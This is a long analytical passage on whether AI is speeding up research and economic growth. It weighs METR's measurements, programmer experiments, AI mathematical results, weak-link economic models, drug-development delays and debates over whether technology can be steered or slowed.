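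Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is so high partly because the earlier rate was so low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better on perplexity than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly because the company trained them after pretraining to reason step by step, and perplexity doesn't measure the gains from that training. The sevenfold figure therefore doesn't show how much AI progress as a whole has accelerated.

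Part of the pattern may also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so the later models would look worse than they are and the curve after GPT-4 would look too flat. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. Toby Ord also suspects that the curve's shape may be an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result.

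In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives a simpler explanation, that ordinary human research explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving these problems, the company could also use computing power it had been unable to exploit.

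OpenAI largely agrees. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation", although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. So although the record is good evidence that OpenAI's models are improving quickly, it is weak evidence that AI is the reason.

A new method can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on several measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which they trained with more trial and error and gave more computing power for each answer. But progress did not accelerate on another measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Models get only five attempts at those problems and can't use outside tools, which may be why the new methods helped less.

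### Why self-reported gains mislead

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the figure they gave for an older model a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought.

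Even careful people find it difficult to estimate how much AI has sped up their work, because they have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it. In METR's first experiment with programmers, in early 2025, participants believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

People also change what they work on. If AI makes it easy to build an elaborate chart, a researcher may build ten that would not have been worth making before. Those charts would have taken weeks without AI, but the research has not advanced by that much. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both figures are self-reported, so the value estimate may be too high as well.

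A large speedup on some tasks produces only a modest speedup overall. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the other half, the whole job gets done only about 1.8 times as fast. The researcher's company may gain less than that if its researchers have to queue for the same chips.

Surveys can also make AI look safer than the evidence warrants. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little support for it. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

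Measuring output avoids relying on people's memory but has other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. For example, if code counts for a third of a researcher's output in the standard formula, eight times as much code multiplies that output by the cube root of eight, which is two. This reasoning assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI systems may write longer programs for the same purpose, or programs that nobody needed. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion, and studies of software output and releases give further reason not to equate code with results.

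### Experiments with programmers

A randomised experiment can measure what AI adds without relying on people's impressions. METR asked experienced programmers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) compares the results of this experiment with those of a second, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools.

| Developers | Start of experiment | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
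|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 members of the original group | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The second experiment suggests an improvement, but both of its confidence intervals include zero. METR also considers the results unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

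The experiment therefore tended to exclude the people and tasks likely to gain most from AI, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. METR also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once or did something else while they waited.

The 19% slowdown is good evidence about experienced programmers working on familiar code in early 2025, but weak evidence about late 2026, because the tools have improved a great deal and Anthropic's researchers do different work with stronger models. The result still shows that skilled people can misjudge whether AI helps them at all.

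### Short tasks and whole projects

In OpenAI's internal data, AI succeeds without help on 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes. That is enough to save people a lot of time, but errors add up in longer work. If a project needed 20 such tasks in a row and any failure ruined it, AI would complete it only about 5% of the time. Real agents do better because they can notice and correct mistakes, but only when someone or something can tell that a step went wrong.

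In "shadow evaluations", AI systems produced their own versions of research papers, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected them. Researchers may judge a rival version of their own work harshly. But a good paper also requires someone to choose a worthwhile question, notice which results are surprising and decide when the evidence is strong enough. A system that does well on short tasks can still fail at any of these.

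METR (2026) describes the same weakness in terms of money. With a small budget, AI agents have done better than people on AI research problems, but people pull ahead as the budget grows because they keep making progress for longer. METR calls the budget at which the two perform equally well the agent's expenditure horizon. If agents kept their lead at every budget on all frontier AI research tasks, that research would count as automated under many companies' definitions. This evidence dates from July 2026 and earlier, so the strongest current models may have longer horizons.

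### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI is speeding up research generally, public records of discoveries should show it. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace starting in January 2026 and found that patterns varied widely by field.

The discovery of software security flaws has accelerated sharply. Developers of the encryption software OpenSSL disclosed six flaws in 2025 but 39 by early August 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. Disclosed flaws in cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, rose from 9 to 36 in less than half a year. The list of flaws that criminals and spies are known to have exploited has grown much more slowly, though exploitation often comes months or years after discovery.

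METR found no clear acceleration in making algorithms more efficient, which is the closest of these fields to AI research. It followed seven long-running series, including ones for a chess program, software for optimisation problems and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The chess program has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in pace. AI contributed five improvements to the language model contest, but they account for a fairly small share of its progress.

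These results seem to conflict with METR's findings at Anthropic. One possible explanation is secrecy, since AI companies have strong reasons not to publish methods that make training cheaper. Another is that people have spent far more on using AI to look for security flaws than on using it to improve a chess program. AI may also be worse at this kind of discovery. METR's series end in August 2026, before some of AI's largest theoretical results, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

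The number of scientific papers is a poor substitute for these records. Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers to the preprint site arXiv in July 2026, about twice as many as in January. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on the site don't contain more theorems, tables or figures than before. Output per author has risen since late 2022, but mostly because papers have more co-authors.

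### AI discoveries in mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can make important discoveries as well as save time. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the largest possible number of such pairs to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

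The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials to map each point in space to another. According to the conjecture, if such a function scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another set of polynomials can reverse it. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions, which also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. To verify it, a computer only has to confirm that the function meets the volume condition and sends two different points to the same place.

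OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September 2026, took 10,000 agents 88 hours, or about a century of combined running time. The agents produced a computer-checkable proof that the equations of fluid flow can lead to infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

How much people contributed to the proof is disputed. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, and carrying out a promising plan in 88 hours is impressive. But the proof would be stronger evidence that AI can replace the people who direct research if the AI had also invented the plan.

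METR points out that people may have contributed expertise that a vague prompt doesn't show, by training the system, choosing the problem or checking the answer. Still, the prompts can be very simple. In an account METR quotes, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and left the mathematical choices to the model.

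Progress on elliptic curves has been more limited. These curves have equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and a curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI made the search more productive, but mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

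### What checkable answers contribute

A reliable check lets an AI system succeed even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose each attempt at a problem independently has a 0.1% chance of success. A thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and 10,000 are almost certain to. Without a check, the system would have about ten correct answers among the 10,000 and no way to recognise them.

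Checks provide training data and also prevent an error early in a long argument from invalidating the steps that depend on it. This helps explain why AI advanced so quickly in mathematics and in computer security, where a crash immediately confirms that a flaw is real.

But easy checking isn't enough. Confirming that a point lies on an elliptic curve is easy, yet the new records came from an old technique. The contest to train a small language model also has a clear score, and AI had contributed little to it by August. A system can use a check to see which attempts worked, but it still has to produce a good attempt, which may be very unlikely if the problem needs a new idea.

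The measurements are also biased toward tasks that are easy to check. The index that METR used at Anthropic consists mainly of tasks whose answers a computer or another model can grade. Researchers have far fewer ways to measure AI's progress at choosing which experiment to run or judging whether a surprising result matters. AI may be improving just as fast at such work, but current data can't show whether it is.

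### Which assumptions the data test

The growth models assume that AI adds to research effort, and the evidence from Anthropic supports this. If METR's central estimates are right, AI has already sped up progress by about 70%, even though people still direct the work. The lowest estimates imply a much smaller effect, but other independent evidence, including the results in mathematics, also suggests that AI has sped up research.

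The data are much less informative about λ, which determines how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If Anthropic's researchers really are 12 times as productive and the pace of progress has only doubled, λ is about 0.3. If they are only twice as productive and exaggerate their gains, λ could be 1. In the first case, AI adds a lot of effort with sharply diminishing returns. In the second, it adds less effort but produces more progress per unit of effort. Both cases fit what METR measured, but they have very different consequences for a company that could run a million AI researchers.

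A year is also too short to estimate β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Without both numbers, nobody can tell from this acceleration whether the returns to research are above the threshold for an intelligence explosion. A single doubling of pace is consistent with Naam's view that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. If the new rate stayed constant, Anthropic would make ten years of its former progress in five years. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising, but METR only compared the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate afterwards.

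The models' condition for an explosion usually also assumes full automation, which Anthropic has not reached. The data also don't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. Compute kept growing, though METR found it grew no faster than before, so extra thinking never had to replace it. A company could give similar research teams the same amount of computing power but different numbers of AI agents, and estimate λ from the differences in their progress. Varying the computing power as well would show how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

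## Why faster research may not mean faster progress

A discovery helps people only after someone has turned it into a product, shown that it works, made enough of it and persuaded people to use it. Andreessen expects AI to help make goods nearly free, and some critics of AI expect a burst of machine research to transform the world within months. Both predictions require these later steps to speed up along with the research. If they don't, accelerationists and the decelerationists who expect a sudden upheaval are both overestimating the effects of faster research. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and the AI industry's dramatic ones to disagreement over whether the later steps will speed up.

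### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) recounts that the economist Michael Kremer later named a theory of production after the seal. In the O-ring theory, a product has its full value only if every step in making it goes right, so the steps' chances of success are multiplied together. Suppose a product takes ten steps, nine of which go right 95% of the time and one only half the time. The whole process then works 32% of the time. If AI makes the nine good steps perfect, that rises to 50%. Improving only the bad step, to 95%, would help more, raising the figure from 32% to 60%.

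Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a related idea to the whole economy. Here the elasticity of substitution, σ, applies to tasks, and if it is below 1, the scarcest tasks hold back the total. Suppose AI does some tasks infinitely well while everything else stays the same. Then

output afterwards / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of national income that those tasks account for today. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti assume that work anyone could do remotely at a computer makes up a third.

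| σ | Gain from infinitely good software | Gain from infinitely good computer work of every kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

If σ were 1, both gains would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3. At that value, doing every kind of computer work perfectly would raise national income by less than a fifth.

These gains happen only once, and over time machines also take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth, however much the existing machines improved. If past trends continue, they project that AI will make incomes in 2060 only 13% higher than steady growth would. In a second projection, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and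 explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5% of tasks always need people, perfecting the other 95% raises output about 3.6-fold, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

The historical estimates are very sensitive to how fast automation is assumed to have been. Jones and Tonetti measured it by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one, a method they call a "heroic measurement". Their main result for business is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

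The forecasts also depend on how soon AI takes over the remaining tasks, which can't be determined from history. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) notes that fast enough automation also overcomes bottlenecks in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

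Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. Making a medicine requires every step to work, so an attacker can stop production by breaking just one. An AI system that excelled only at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it made people much richer. Weak links are therefore a reason to doubt forecasts of sudden abundance, but they don't address concerns about misuse.

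### A drug that takes ten years

Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials and approval. Unlimited intelligence would remove the two years of thinking, but the drug would still take eight years, so development would be only 1.25 times as fast.

But AI could also shorten some of the eight years. Suppose they consist of one year of laboratory and animal tests, three years of planning trials and finding patients, three years of treating and monitoring those patients, and one year of official review. AI might halve the time needed for the laboratory and animal tests and the review. It might also cut planning and recruitment to a year by searching medical records for suitable patients and preparing the paperwork. The drug would then take five years, half as long as before.

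The three years of watching patients are harder to shorten, because faster research doesn't make the body respond to treatment sooner. Researchers can sometimes use an early sign instead of the final outcome, such as the amount of virus in the blood of someone with HIV. If that reduced the three years to one, the drug would take three years in total. But early signs can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a sign of danger, and a trial found that some of these drugs increased deaths.

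AI could also produce more medicines without making any single one arrive sooner. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI chose candidates well enough for two in ten to succeed, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines. A long delay postpones benefits, but the number of medicines that eventually arrive depends more on the supply of good candidates and on how many trials companies can fund and recruit patients for.

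### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which contains everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which contains everything that requires someone or something to be there. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector, even though they also take a lot of thought. Kording and Marinescu argue that the sectors need each other. A better recipe is of little use without a cook and ingredients, and a smarter controller can only run a machine up to its mechanical limits.

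In their model, workers move to whichever sector pays more, and the outputs of the two sectors combine with a σ of 0.6. If physical production stays fixed, total output has a ceiling however much AI there is. If the intelligence sector accounted for half of all income, the ceiling would be 2.8 times the starting level, by the formula above.

Plentiful AI raises wages for physical work by making it more productive, but it also pushes office workers into physical jobs, where the extra competition lowers wages. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, AI takes over a growing share of intelligence tasks while the amount of AI capital stays fixed, and wages rise and then fall. If AI capital instead doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off.

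These results depend on intelligence and physical work being poor substitutes. If they are good substitutes (σ above 1), perhaps because online lessons can replace classrooms, more AI can keep raising output, and eventually wages, without limit. But wages are then more likely to fall while automation is under way.

Nobody has measured this σ directly. Kording and Marinescu borrowed 0.6 from research on how easily machines replace workers in American manufacturing, reasoning that machines resemble physical inputs and workers resemble intelligence. They also chose two other settings to illustrate a rise and fall in wages. With a heavier weight on the physical sector, wages only rise, so the fall is a possibility rather than a forecast. The ceiling on output is a firmer result because it follows from any σ below 1, but it applies only while physical production can't grow.

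Some of their evidence that intelligence saturates is weak. They note that the highest earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than people just below them in income, but this comparison covers only the narrow range of human intelligence, and luck and choice of career also affect pay. The record of computing is more relevant. Computers became exponentially cheaper for decades, yet information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth.

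### Whether skill in mathematics carries over

Kording and Marinescu allow for AI taking over all remote work. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that this will happen soon, even if AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and programming. He observed on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2026 that people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard subjects well. But he argued that a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics and sold mathematical advice to the world would not get rich, because demand for the advice is small and the skill doesn't improve other work enough.

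For Hanson, the main question is whether intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning or a huge collection of particular skills, and he thinks the second is more likely. In his view, clever people mostly have better brain hardware, which lets them use the same inherited skills faster and more reliably. If he is right, an AI system that rapidly improved itself at mathematics and code would not learn most other jobs much faster than before, and it would take decades to spread through the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

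Some of Hanson's supporting evidence is poor. He writes that AI companies' revenue has plateaued, but Anthropic's securities filing that month showed quarterly revenue about 12 times that of a year earlier. He also expects any large gain in programmers' productivity to raise companies' total spending on them, which has not noticeably happened. A reader replied that better-informed executives began adapting only about six months earlier and have not yet made a yearly hiring plan. Total pay could also stay flat if AI did work that companies would otherwise hire programmers to do.

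These objections don't refute his main argument. Developers could avoid the problem he describes by training AI separately for each job, and automated researchers might make that cheap. But developers would still lack enough training data for work that is hard to check, such as running a company.

Another reader suggested that AI's gains are slow to appear because it works through human organisations. If a programmer used AI to rewrite part of a company's software so that it ran three times as fast, colleagues might still reject the change, because they would have to understand and trust it before accepting it.

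### What faster coding has produced

Software provides the best test of weak links so far, because AI is more advanced there than in most work and programmers leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request asks colleagues to accept changes, and a release is a version ready for users.

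| What developers produced | Level with AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits came with only a 30% increase in releases. Some of the measured gain in commits may reflect developers adopting new tools when they are busy. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, a much smaller increase than with the AI tools.

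Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.25 between the code that reaches each stage and the human work done there. By a rough calculation from their figures, unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9% if AI helped with nothing else. Agents that work alongside the developer have raised releases by 20%, so they must also help at later stages. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving further along the chain as the tools improve, and that the gap may narrow.

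The number of releases may understate the gains, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single fix. But the evidence from users is also discouraging. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, including Apple's and Google's, yet total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be saving a lot of money.

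*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The paper estimates that using AI raised output by about 46%, based on comparing developers with their own earlier records and with colleagues in the same month. The gain was large in newer code but small and uncertain in code from before 2022. The pull requests also got bigger, so developers did not reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

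The extra code had to pass through review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by automating:

- the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%
- the share that an AI system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%
- the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%

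The share of changes that developers later undid stayed stable, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It is weaker evidence against subtle security flaws or hard-to-maintain code, which can stay hidden for years. The study also doesn't measure what the added code was worth to the company.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls verification the ultimate weak link, because even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, human oversight, would limit growth. The experience of the company that He and colleagues describe suggests that this limit lasts only while people insist on checking the work. An accelerationist can point out that the company got past a bottleneck within months and saw no obvious damage. A decelerationist can answer that it did so partly by checking less carefully, and that there would be the same pressure to check less in work where mistakes are much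 more dangerous.

### Productivity in the whole economy

If AI were already transforming the economy, workers should be producing much more per hour. American output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures fluctuate, and these are preliminary. Over the full year, growth was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

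Productivity grew faster in the latest year than its average of 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. But it has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, and the latest year was no better than that average. The figures therefore show a healthy economy without a visible acceleration from AI. They can't rule out a modest effect, since productivity growth might have slowed without AI.

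If companies need years to reorganise around a new technology, both sides should also expect no rapid growth yet. Economic Innovation Group describes ideas spreading more slowly between companies, which would delay the gains further.

The Tribune also reports that workers received 53.0% of economic output in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. After inflation, hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year, about half as fast as productivity. These figures fit the worry that automation benefits owners more than workers, but they don't show that AI is the cause.

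### Robots, simulation and automated laboratories

One reply to the weak-link argument is that AI will remove the physical bottlenecks too. Robots could do the manual work, simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run the others day and night. In Kording and Marinescu's model, physical production would then grow, raising the ceiling on output.

Some doubt that robots can improve as fast as software. The average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or about 5% a year, and the decline is slowing. The price of having AI do a given task halves roughly every six months. But price is an incomplete measure of progress in robotics. If robots are clumsy mainly because of poor software, better AI could make the same machines useful for many more jobs.

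The 2026 statistics show little sign of such a change. Output per hour in American manufacturing, which already uses many robots, grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter. Because factories take time to build and refit, this figure reflects how far robots have spread more than what the newest ones can do.

Simulation works best where scientists already have good data or reliable equations. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shape of many proteins in minutes, while finding a shape in the laboratory used to take months or years. AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of known protein shapes, but no comparable record exists of how whole human bodies respond to new drugs. Hanson wrote in November 2026 that simulated physics had so far brought only limited gains in training AI for physical work.

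Automated laboratories can make checking a new bottleneck, as AI has in software. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley, California, announced that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the lab had made no new materials, because the automated analysis had misidentified some of the products. The robots had sped up the mixing and heating, but people still had to identify the products.

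### Delay that people choose

Another reply is that much of the delay comes from rules, which people can change. Moderna, for example, designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later. Nearly all of that time went on testing and manufacturing, so a cleverer designer could hardly have made the vaccine arrive sooner. But this was far faster than the usual decade, because the government paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, companies overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and regulators examined the data as they came in.

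Governments could do some of this for other diseases if they were willing to pay for it, but not all of it. Covid was so common that a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers appeared within months. A treatment meant to prevent dementia may need years to show any effect, regardless of regulation.

Some delays also exist for good reasons. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly asked for more evidence about a sedative called thalidomide, which kept it off the American market. In other countries it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. AI could help a reviewer like Kelsey read an application in days instead of months without weakening the standard. Skipping the tests she asked for would save more time, but patients would then take a drug that nobody had shown to be safe.

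## Whether technology can be steered or slowed

Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market while companies sold it in dozens of other countries. Many accelerationists think rules can do little more than keep a technology out of one country. In their view, if an invention is possible, somebody will make it, and a country that holds back only lets others get there first. This is a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path and society has to adapt to it.

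### Inventions that more than one person made

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that inventions combine existing things, much as Martin Weitzman's theory later did, and that somebody was bound to build a steamboat once there were boats and steam engines.

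The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that even a discovery with only one known discoverer would usually have been made by someone else, because scientists drop a problem when they read that a rival has solved it. Scientists also rush to publish, which makes sense only if they expect competition.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone could produce most of this pattern. He imagined 1,000 people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. The table compares the result with the 264 multiple discoveries that Merton studied.

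| People who reach for the same apple | Apples expected by chance | Merton's discoveries with that many discoverers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

Discoveries with five or more discoverers are more common than chance predicts, probably because some discoveries are easier to make than others. Otherwise, Price's model fits the data closely. In the model, 368 of the 1,000 apples are never picked. Simultaneous discovery can therefore be common even if people miss more than a third of what they could have found at the time.

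Inventions that people overlook may still be made later, but the wait can be very long. The flying shuttle, which John Kay patented in 1733, let one weaver do roughly the work of two. It needed little more than wood and string, so weavers could have had it many centuries earlier. Historians also can't count the possible inventions that nobody ever made, so lists of discoveries made independently by several people will always make invention look more inevitable than it is.

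The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more careful version of the determinist claim. He thinks that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This is plausible, but it includes no date, so a government could delay a dangerous technology by 50 years without contradicting it.

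### Technologies that people delayed or gave up

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones. His examples include asbestos, the insecticide DDT, and CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer. But giving up a technology that has already spread can take a long time. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

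Cases in which people declined to build something are more relevant to frontier AI. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. American engineers designed a spacecraft, Orion, to be propelled by nuclear explosions, and the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space helped to end the project. Restraint is less reliable when cheating is easy to hide and promises a large advantage. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Advanced AI offers much larger rewards than human cloning, so it may be closer to the case of Soviet biological weapons.

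In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that people whose skills and equipment would lose their value because of an innovation turn to law or violence when they can't compete. He retells a story that the city council of Danzig had the inventor of a ribbon loom secretly drowned in 1579. About 25 years later, somebody in the Netherlands invented the loom again.

Mokyr thinks Europe kept innovating partly because it consisted of many competing states. A guild could ban a machine in its own city, but a rival city could adopt it and prosper. His work gives accelerationists good reason to ask who would profit from a slowdown. It also implies that resistance can succeed if it covers all the competitors. That may be easier with frontier AI, since far fewer companies can build it than could build a loom.

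Belief in inevitability can also help bring a technology about. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this belief to the historian Henry Adams, who noticed that coal output kept doubling and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge declared machine superintelligence inevitable, although he could not say how people would build it. Ten years later he added that competitors would stop at nothing to get there first because so much depended on it.

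The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but he argues that a faster one always replaces it. Bostrom makes the weaker claim that superintelligence is likely if current trends continue and nothing makes it impossible. Fisher and Severini argue that confidence like Vinge's reinforces itself. A company that expects its rivals to build superintelligence whatever happens will hurry to be first, which convinces the rivals that they were right to hurry too. AI's progress since early 2025 has weakened the case of the sceptics in their paper, who doubted that AI would transform society, but Fisher and Severini's argument about competition doesn't depend on those doubts.

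The usual case for racing also fits poorly with the evidence on simultaneous discovery. If others soon repeat any invention, the first inventor's lead is short and not worth great risks. The lead matters much more if the winner can use it to pull further ahead, for instance through recursive self-improvement.

### When, in what order and in whose hands

Even if a technology is bound to arrive, people may influence when it comes, what comes before it and who controls it. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon realised that it could be used to make a bomb. Somebody would probably have built one eventually, but it mattered a great deal that Nazi Germany never did.

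In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed that governments should try to influence the order in which technologies are developed. He called this differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. In biology, for example, he wanted faster work on vaccines, diagnostic tests and protective equipment, and as much delay as possible for biological weapons.

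If somebody will be able to engineer a deadly virus in 10 years, but a reliable defence won't exist for 15, people will be vulnerable for the five years in between.

- If all research goes twice as fast, the virus arrives after 5 years and the defence after 7.5, which leaves two and a half dangerous years.
- If all research goes half as fast, there are ten dangerous years.
- If only the defence arrives five years sooner, there are none.

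Slowing everything equally can therefore increase the danger, which is a point in the accelerationists' favour. But speeding everything up helps only if research is the slow part of building a defence. If people spend those five years building factories and fitting air filters, faster research only makes the virus arrive sooner.

### Defensive acceleration

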